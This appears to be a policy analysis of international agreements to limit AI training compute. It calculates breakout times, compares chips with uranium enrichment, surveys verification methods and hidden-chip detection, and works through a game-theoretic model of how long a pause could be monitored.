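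Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that if the deal collapsed after years of building data centres, developers could use all of them at once, and AI might improve much faster than it would have without a deal. How much this matters depends on the danger without a deal. If an uncontrolled race is 99 percent likely to cause human extinction, a faster race can add little to the risk. But if the risk is 10 percent, and a shortage of compute would have kept progress slow, the accumulated compute could make things much worse.

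Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side can disable the other's chips. In Forethought's description, the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running, so China could stop them by withholding the messages. This makes the United States easier to hurt and so makes its promise more believable, as Volpe thinks exposed nuclear plants do for their owners. Neither country could rely on its own chips as insurance against the other breaking the deal, so each would rely on its ability to disable the other's chips.

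The online critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A is only half a deal because it has no procedures for making decisions. This is a serious gap, because someone would have to decide when models could improve and by how much. Scher and colleagues' draft has such procedures, but they could fail when breakout time is shrinking. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower a training limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. If one of them benefited from the higher limit, it could restore that limit by vetoing the change.

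### Calculating compute breakout time

Compute breakout time is the time a party would need to perform a given amount of forbidden training with the chips it has:

breakout time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × operations per second of each × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's maximum speed that training achieves. It is below 100 percent because chips spend some of their time waiting for data. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit format that the draft treaty uses for counting. The table assumes 40 percent utilization. Its figures are simple arithmetic, not published estimates.

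| H100s | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | Time to perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | About 5 years | About 2,500 years |
| 10,000 | About 3 days | About 4 years |
| 100,000 | About 7 hours | About 5 months |

The first column uses the draft treaty's limit for new models. The second uses a hypothetical danger level 500 times higher.

These figures help explain the 16-chip threshold. An unmonitored group of that size would take about five years to reach the limit on new models. Scher and colleagues estimate two years, because they assume 50 percent utilization and an 8-bit format that doubles the H100's speed. Even two years would be too slow to be practical for most developers. But ten such groups working together would need a tenth as long, so the draft also forbids networking them.

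The treaty limit provides almost no delay at large declared sites. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass it within a working day. But a site could exceed the limit well before its training became dangerous, just as Iran was still far from having weapons material when it enriched uranium slightly above 3.67 percent in 2019. If the danger level were 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the site would have to keep training for about five months to reach it. If inspectors noticed the breach within a day, other governments would have nearly all of that time to respond.

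These times resemble the theoretical minimums that Iran Watch publishes. They leave out the time needed to prepare data, run experiments and recover from failed attempts. They also assume a fixed number of chips, although a government that had decided to break out would probably try to add more.

### How far the comparison with enrichment holds

Chips, like centrifuges, are specialised machines that inspectors can count, and a site's capacity is roughly the number of machines multiplied by what each can do. Chip supply is also unusually concentrated. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a type of machine essential to producing them. Iran learned to build its own centrifuges, but very few countries could replace these companies.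 China has made the most visible progress towards doing so.

A data centre can probably switch to forbidden work faster than an enrichment plant can, because the chips that run models for customers can also train a new one with little set-up time. The draft treaty would let inspectors slow the switch by restricting the connections between chips, since training a large model usually requires chips to exchange much more data than running one does. Restricting these connections is comparable to disconnecting the pipes between centrifuges.

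Chips also become obsolete or wear out within a few years, so over a long agreement chip factories matter more than existing chips. The draft treaty reflects this by presuming approval for chip sales between members but requiring both American and Chinese consent for every transfer of chip-making equipment.

The comparison between models and uranium stocks is weaker. A trained model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers that training has adjusted. Like enriched uranium, they are a kind of stored work, because a developer who starts with them can skip most of the training that produced them. Scher and colleagues therefore set the limit on further training of older models ten times lower than the limit for new ones. By the same arithmetic as before, 16 H100s could reach the lower limit in six months.

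Trained models are harder to account for than uranium because they can be copied. Iran could ship its uranium abroad, and inspectors could weigh what remained, but no one can show in the same way that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and they think it is already too late to stop people from using the many that are publicly available. A state also needs more uranium for each additional bomb, whereas it could run as many copies of one dangerous model as it has chips for.

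The amount of training that makes a model dangerous is the hardest number to estimate. For Iran, the choice of target changed breakout time by only about 35 percent, but estimates of the AI danger threshold could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. With 10,000 H100s, breakout would take about five months if the threshold is 5 × 10²⁵ operations and about 40 years if it is 5 × 10²⁷.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they chose a conservative limit on training operations. That is a reasonable precaution, but it makes any breakout time calculated from the limit much less certain than the arithmetic suggests. Some recent models also perform better when they use more compute to answer each question, which a limit on training doesn't cover.

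A further difficulty is that better training algorithms shorten breakout time. The separative work needed to produce a kilogram of 90 percent enriched uranium from natural uranium, with the same tails assay, stays the same however good centrifuges become. In AI, the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a training run that takes 10,000 H100s four years today would take them 16 months with next year's algorithms and about five months with those of the year after. Progress can also come suddenly. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind most language models, alone reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2.

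If that trend continued, a violator could finish sooner by waiting. Someone with 16 H100s who started training today would take five years to produce a model at the limit, but someone who waited 18 months and then used better methods could match it about two and a half years from now. The ban on research in Scher and colleagues' draft therefore matters as much as the limit on chips, because without the ban the 16-chip threshold would soon be too high.

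Plan A deals with this by letting compute grow while tightly restricting new algorithms. *Additional research for Plan A*, an online discussion, explains that algorithms would spread to secret projects but chips would not. This is a sensible way to protect monitored projects' lead over hidden ones, although it increases the stock of compute that worries Forethought. It also partly conflicts with making all research public, since any better method developed despite the restrictions would reach everyone at once.

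Researchers also increasingly use AI models to write code and run experiments, so each advance may make the next one faster. Uranium enrichment gets easier as it proceeds too, but specialists can calculate how much work remains. Nobody has a reliable formula for how much the latest models will speed up the development of their successors.

Chips also have far more civilian users than centrifuges. The 16-chip threshold would affect few individuals, since that many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* adds that ordinary phones and laptops do not contain such chips, and that hundreds of weaker chips are a poor substitute because of delays and limited memory. But the threshold is very low for companies, and would bring almost every commercial AI data centre under inspection.

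A data centre large enough to be commercially useful fails a simple breakout test, as a commercial enrichment plant would. Its safety would depend on who controlled it and how closely others could watch it, not on its size. Civilian use would also make enforcement more disruptive. The draft treaty requires operators to switch off chips whenever inspectors cannot be confident about how they are being used. A government might accept that for a research cluster but resist it for a site that hospitals and banks relied on, so a party that wanted to cheat could choose such a site.

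### A lead in compute as leverage

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Even supporters of an agreement disagree about whether the resulting US advantage makes one more likely.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, recommend extending the American lead. They argue that this would give the United States more time to manage the risks of AI and more leverage in negotiations. They are not certain that slowing AI development would be worthwhile, and a lead appeals to them because it would be useful with or without a deal.

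Supporters of export controls add that China would be more willing to accept a mutual pause if it expected to lose a race. They argue that the United States should give up its advantage in chips only as part of an agreement, because giving China equal access beforehand would give away the main thing the United States had to offer and leave China in a better position to refuse.

Critics answer that the United States already has plenty of leverage and that trust is scarcer. Washington did not present its chip controls as a step towards a joint pause, so China has little reason to expect one in return for concessions. Chips also have such wide civilian uses that restricting them looks more like an oil embargo than a refusal to sell fighter aircraft, and governments usually regard embargoes as hostile. Critics think easing the controls would restore some of the lost trust, though not all of it.

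*AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from the American think tank R Street, opposes any deal that would trade away the US lead in AI. It supports talks but warns that if the United States limited its own companies, other countries could catch up or overtake it. It cites Japan, which left the naval treaty system in 1934 and built freely while other navies were still organised around the limits, and the Soviet Union, which secretly developed biological weapons after signing the 1972 ban. It adds that AI has no measure equivalent to a warship's tonnage.

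The Soviet example is stronger because Japan withdrew openly, which gave its rivals a chance to respond. However, the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system, and the compute proposals depend on one. They would also count chips and training operations instead of tonnage. R Street is right that such a count might not correspond closely to what a model can do, but that is a better argument for wide safety margins than against any limit.

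The disagreement resembles Volpe's distinction between a threat and a promise. A larger stock of chips makes an American threat to win a race more believable but an American promise to stop less reassuring. If 5 × 10²⁶ operations were enough to train a dangerous model, a country with 100,000 H100s could break out in five months and a country with 10,000 in four years. The country with fewer chips could not train its own model in time to respond to a breach, so it would have a reason to hide chips beforehand or refuse the agreement.

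A lead is therefore most useful for getting the other side to negotiate, and it becomes an obstacle if the leader insists on keeping all of it. Scher and colleagues propose giving the United States and China equal vetoes, and accept that the United States would lose its technological lead. Plan A would let other companies catch up and give each country the power to disable the other's chips. An American government that had spent years building the lead would find either proposal hard to accept.

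The lead may also be worth less than the difference in chips suggests. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China expects the gap to close, it has a reason to wait for better terms. The United States would get the most for its lead by negotiating early, while the lead was still large, but that is when its leaders would feel the least need for a deal.

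## Whether a compute limit can be monitored for long enough

A compute agreement, like a limit on enrichment, protects its members only while detection and response together take less time than a breakout. As algorithms improve, inspectors have to look for smaller groups of chips, and a growing supply of chips lets a violator train faster. Monitoring that is good enough when governments sign may therefore be too slow a year or two later.

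### Known, new and hidden chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and sorts their measures into three tasks for inspectors: supervising the chips they know about, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding any chips that a country has not declared. It assesses whether each task would remain possible as the compute needed for a violation fell. It covers only specialised AI chips and leaves out legal and commercial obstacles, which could stop an agreement before the technical ones do.

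Supervising known chips is the monitoring task that depends least on the amount of compute. Inspectors can watch chips in monitored buildings with cameras and measure their power use and network traffic. If doubts remain, the operator can cut the power to the whole building. With a lower limit, inspectors have to cover more buildings, which costs more, but no single chip becomes harder to watch. This task also gets the most attention in the eight proposals.

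Tracking new chips is feasible because few companies make them. Besides TSMC and ASML, the supply chain depends on SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the only producers of the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could follow every chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and governments could halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory could not make frontier AI chips today. Even if one became possible later, it would be larger and easier to find than the data centres inspectors would be looking for by then.

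Finding hidden chips is the task that fails first. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, has identified the buildings that house 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. It has traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That million is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

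Outsiders can usually detect a site with about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if its owner makes no effort to hide it. A site that large draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings, and there are far more of them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. They cannot rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

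The figure of 10,000 comes from a single open study, in which a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better with secret sources, so the true figure could be lower. Koopmanschap and Barten also say the range for deliberately hidden sites is very uncertain.

Plan A's supporters are more optimistic. In a summary of a podcast about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. But the remaining 1 percent of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000, enough for twenty sites of 10,000 chips each, which can still matter if one country holds most of them.

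Whether a hidden site of 10,000 chips is dangerous depends on how much training a dangerous model needs. The table shows how many H100s a violator would need to finish that training within a year at 40 percent utilization, assuming better algorithms keep cutting the required operations by a factor of three each year.

| Operations needed today | H100s needed today | After one year | After two years |
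|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 4,000 | 1,300 | 450 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 40,000 | 13,000 | 4,500 |
| 5 × 10²⁷ | 400,000 | 130,000 | 45,000 |

In the middle row, the number falls below 10,000 after about 15 months. This takes more than three years if the danger level is ten times higher. If it is ten times lower, a dangerous site is already too small to find reliably. Nobody knows which row is right, or therefore how long satellite detection will remain adequate.

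### Methods that exist and methods that need development

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways to check what countries do with their chips, and recommends tracking chips rather than looking for secret buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, but there are tens of thousands of data centres, most of which contain no AI chips. Developers are also learning to train one model across several distant sites, so a large training run may not need a large building.

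Their rough estimates of development times, made in late 2024, show how much of the technology was missing.

| Method | How it works | Estimated time to develop |
|---|---|---|
| Registry and inspection | Owners declare their chips, and inspectors count them | Under 1 year |
| Connection limits | Small groups of chips have fast links to each other but only slow links to the outside | Under 1 year |
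| Activity signatures | Inspectors measure power use and network traffic during approved work, then watch for changes | Under 2 years |
| Location checks | Servers estimate where a chip is from how quickly it replies | 2 to 4 years |
| Re-running declared work | A trusted data centre repeats samples of the work and compares the results | 1 to 5 years |
| Secure processors | A tamper-resistant device beside each AI chip monitors or restricts what it does | 2 to 5 years |

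Connection limits, which would slow a switch from running models to training them, are the most promising method that inspectors could use soon. A group of about a hundred chips can run a finished model for customers and send out little more than text, so operators could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips with only slow links between them. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code. The limits might prevent some permitted uses, such as generating video, and they would stop working if developers found ways to train with much less communication.

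Re-running can reveal much more about a model, including its design and training data, but it requires a data centre that both governments trust not to leak secrets. Scher and Thiergart think setting one up could take years of joint work, because each side would worry that the other had tampered with the hardware. Secure processors raise the same problem. Replacing most of the world's AI chips with new designs would also take more than a year, although engineers might be able to fit some devices to existing chips.

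Access can make up for missing technology. An inspector who can enter the building and read the code does not need a secure processor, so the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues begins with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips. But the code may be among a government's most closely guarded secrets, and the trade-off between transparency and security is therefore worst when the technology is least developed. Scher and Thiergart still conclude that countries could probably verify many agreements soon if their leaders wanted to enough. They are less hopeful about a world with superintelligent AI, which might find ways around any method designed today.

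Monitoring equipment looks cheap compared with data centres. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial monitoring hardware for Plan A would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. These figures cover declared sites, and the cost of finding hidden ones is much harder to estimate.

### Why a pause leaves less time to respond

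An agreement can become harder to defend because the violator gets faster, even if inspectors work as quickly as before. Gan models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Both stop developing stronger AI but continue safety research. The follower may then resume development in secret.

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader's more advanced work. In Gan's example, diffusion closes about 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month, so it helps a great deal at first and hardly at all near the end. For this reason, the follower would need 12 months, rather than six, to draw level with a leader that has stopped. The leader keeps its lead if:

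detection time + time to restart < catch-up time

The leader responds by restarting its own development. If the pause is due to end before the leader can restart, the scheduled end replaces the left-hand side.

While both countries comply, the gap between their models stays the same but their stocks of chips grow. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speeds up with the square root of compute. A secret programme started a year into the pause would therefore do its own research twice as fast as one started on the first day. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two.

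Suppose the leader takes ten months to detect a breach and can restart immediately. If the breach comes at the start of the pause, the leader has two months left to respond. If it comes after a year of compliance, ten months is too long, because the follower would overtake the leader about six weeks before the breach was detected. Inspectors could meet the same standard throughout and still fail, and comparing the two countries' models would not reveal the problem in advance.

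### How much monitoring is enough, and how much is too much

Gan also asks whether both governments would choose to join and comply. Gan's example gives each outcome a value on an arbitrary scale. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, and an open race is worth 1.0. If one country breaks out while its rival keeps waiting, the first gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. A government that discovers a breach in time will restart, because a race is worth more to it (1.0) than waiting (0.6).

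A government that complies gets a certain payoff of 2.5, while one that cheats gets 1.0 if it is discovered in time and 3.2 if it isn't. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of discovery in time reaches about 32 percent, so monitoring can deter a breach even if it is far from certain to find it.

Let *m* be the average number of findings per month that monitoring would produce during a breach, and let *w* be the number of months in which a finding would still be useful. If restarting is immediate, *w* equals the catch-up time. The chance of discovery in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*), so deterrence requires:

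m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)] ÷ w = 0.383 ÷ w

At the start, when *w* is 12 months, monitoring needs to produce 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average.

The other bound is what governments will pay. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race to each of them, and Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 × *m* for each country. Neither will accept monitoring that costs more than the whole gain:

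m ≤ 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.056

An agreement is possible only while deterrence needs less monitoring than both countries will pay for. The two amounts are equal when *w* is 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The window starts at the breach, not at its detection. In the example, the follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed | Value of cooperation after monitoring costs | Better than a race (1.0)? |
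|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

At month 24, enough inspection could still deter a breach, but both governments would rather race than pay for it. Plan A's pause runs from 2035 to 2040, so on these numbers it would need much better terms to last the full 60 months.

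The test is also lenient. At the minimum level of monitoring, a government that cheated would escape timely discovery 68 percent of the time. Even the highest level that both countries would agree to would miss about half of all breaches in a 12-month window. Reducing the chance of escape to 10 percent would require about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate at that highest level. A government that feared extinction from a rival's superintelligence would probably want more than the removal of the rival's incentive to cheat, because the rival might miscalculate.

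### What would move the date

Gan repeats the calculation with different assumptions.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
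| Diffusion provides 41 percent of the follower's early progress, not 81 | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader, but is six months behind | Never holds |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead would be decisive | 12.4 |

Matched safety research makes cooperation more valuable. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 2.3 to 1.6 percent, a reduction of 32 percent. Gan then applies the same proportional cut to the 10 percent risk assumed in the agreement example, which raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6 and shortens the critical window to 5.44 months. Because the percentage comes from a different calculation, the result shows roughly how large the effect might be, but it is not an estimate of what safety research would achieve.

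An agreement is harder to keep when rivals are more equal, so cheap, fast inspection matters most between close competitors. At the start, a follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring would shorten the critical window to 3.45 months, which is less than the catch-up time, so an agreement could at least begin.

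This gives supporters of chip export controls an argument that does not depend on bargaining leverage, because a follower with fewer chips leaves more time to respond to a breach. However, the follower would have less to gain from cooperation and more from cheating if the leader would probably win a race. If the leader expected to gain 55 percent of the control that a race would decide, instead of half, the last workable month would fall from 18.9 to 10.8.

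### How far to trust the numbers

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, but the result is very sensitive to them. The agreement example assumes a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race, while the chance is 80 percent in the simulation of AI development behind it. With the simulation's risks, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would at first rather wait than respond to a breach by racing, so its threat to restart would not be believable. Safety research would make the threat believable after 6.1 months, and the agreement would hold only from then until month 10.4. In a less dangerous version of the simulation, with a 28 percent risk of catastrophe from racing, governments gain so little from cooperation that the agreement ends almost immediately.

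The price of monitoring is just as uncertain. At the start of the example, monitoring uses up 57 percent of the gain from cooperation, and that gain includes the value of a much lower risk of catastrophe. If the hardware costs less than $10 billion, that share looks far too high for declared sites, and willingness to pay should not be the main obstacle. But Gan's formula also assumes that governments can always buy more findings. Koopmanschap and Barten's results suggest that this may not be possible for small hidden sites, however much governments spend.

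Gan calculates the follower's catch-up time but assumes that the follower has 12 months to respond to a breach by the leader. If that period also shrinks as compute grows, and 12 months of full-speed progress would give the leader a decisive advantage, the agreement lasts only until month 12.4. It still lasts until month 18.9 if a decisive advantage would require AI that outperforms top human experts in every field.

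The follower may also gain little by drawing level. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the stationary leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches expert-level AI first, in month 39.6. Catching up is a disaster for the leader only if a temporary advantage is useful, for example in a cyberattack or a military crisis. If all that matters is who reaches the final level first, the 12-month limit is too strict for a breach by the follower.

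The model omits several factors that would make an agreement harder. Every finding in it is true, so a false alarm never restarts a race, and its cost of monitoring leaves out the military secrets that inspectors might learn. The model also omits repeated renewals, which could make cooperation easier because each government would have future benefits to lose.

The date of 18.9 months is therefore not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The finding that the time to respond shrinks as the pause continues is much more secure, and it holds in all of Gan's variations that leave any time to respond. If AI development takes 36 months instead of 18, the last workable month moves only from 18.9 to 19.1. But the shrinkage depends on the assumption that the supply of compute keeps growing, which governments could change.

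### What a cap on chip production would change

Gan treats the growth of compute as given and doesn't calculate the effect of stopping it. Setting that growth to zero in the same equations gives a catch-up time of about 15 months, which stays constant throughout the pause. If growth stopped after the first year, catch-up time would settle at about 10 months, still above the critical window. A cap that allowed factories to make only enough chips to replace worn-out ones would roughly stop compute growth, but it would also give up much of the economic growth that makes the more permissive proposals attractive.

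A cap would not stop algorithms from improving. Suppose a country with 100,000 H100s needs five months to perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and that over a year its stock of chips would quadruple without a cap while better methods cut the operations needed by two-thirds.

| Policy | Breakout time after one year |
|---|---|
| No cap, research continues | 12 days |
| Production cap only | 7 weeks |
| Research ban only | 5 weeks |
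| Production cap and research ban | 5 months |

Breakout time shrinks faster in this simple calculation than in Gan's model, because the calculation counts only training operations and ignores the research needed to use them well. It still shows why capping production would be only a partial remedy. Keeping breakout time where it was would also require a ban on research, which is much harder to check than a limit on factories. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 candidate methods, aimed at covert projects, declared high-risk organisations, the use of declared chips, and wider proliferation. It ranks them by an informal judgment of costs and benefits, so there is little evidence yet of how well they would work against a determined government.

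A longer pause could raise or lower the risk from hidden sites. *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, an online post, argues that the longer a complete pause lasts, the greater the risk that someone secretly builds superintelligence. That is right if algorithms keep improving or new chips reach hidden sites. But if inspectors track all new production, a hidden site cannot replace its chips as they wear out, and its capacity should decline after a few years. Stopping or sharply limiting production makes that tracking easier.

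On the other hand, a cap makes hidden chips matter more because it limits growth in the declared stock. A secret stock of 100,000 chips would be about 0.5 percent of today's 20.2 million. If the declared stock quadrupled each year for two years, that share would fall to about 0.03 percent, and declared projects could more easily overtake a secret one once they restarted. Growth in declared compute therefore offers some protection against sneak-out, whereas a cap protects against breakout at declared sites. The case for a cap is strongest if governments are confident that they have found nearly all existing chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect that task to fail first.
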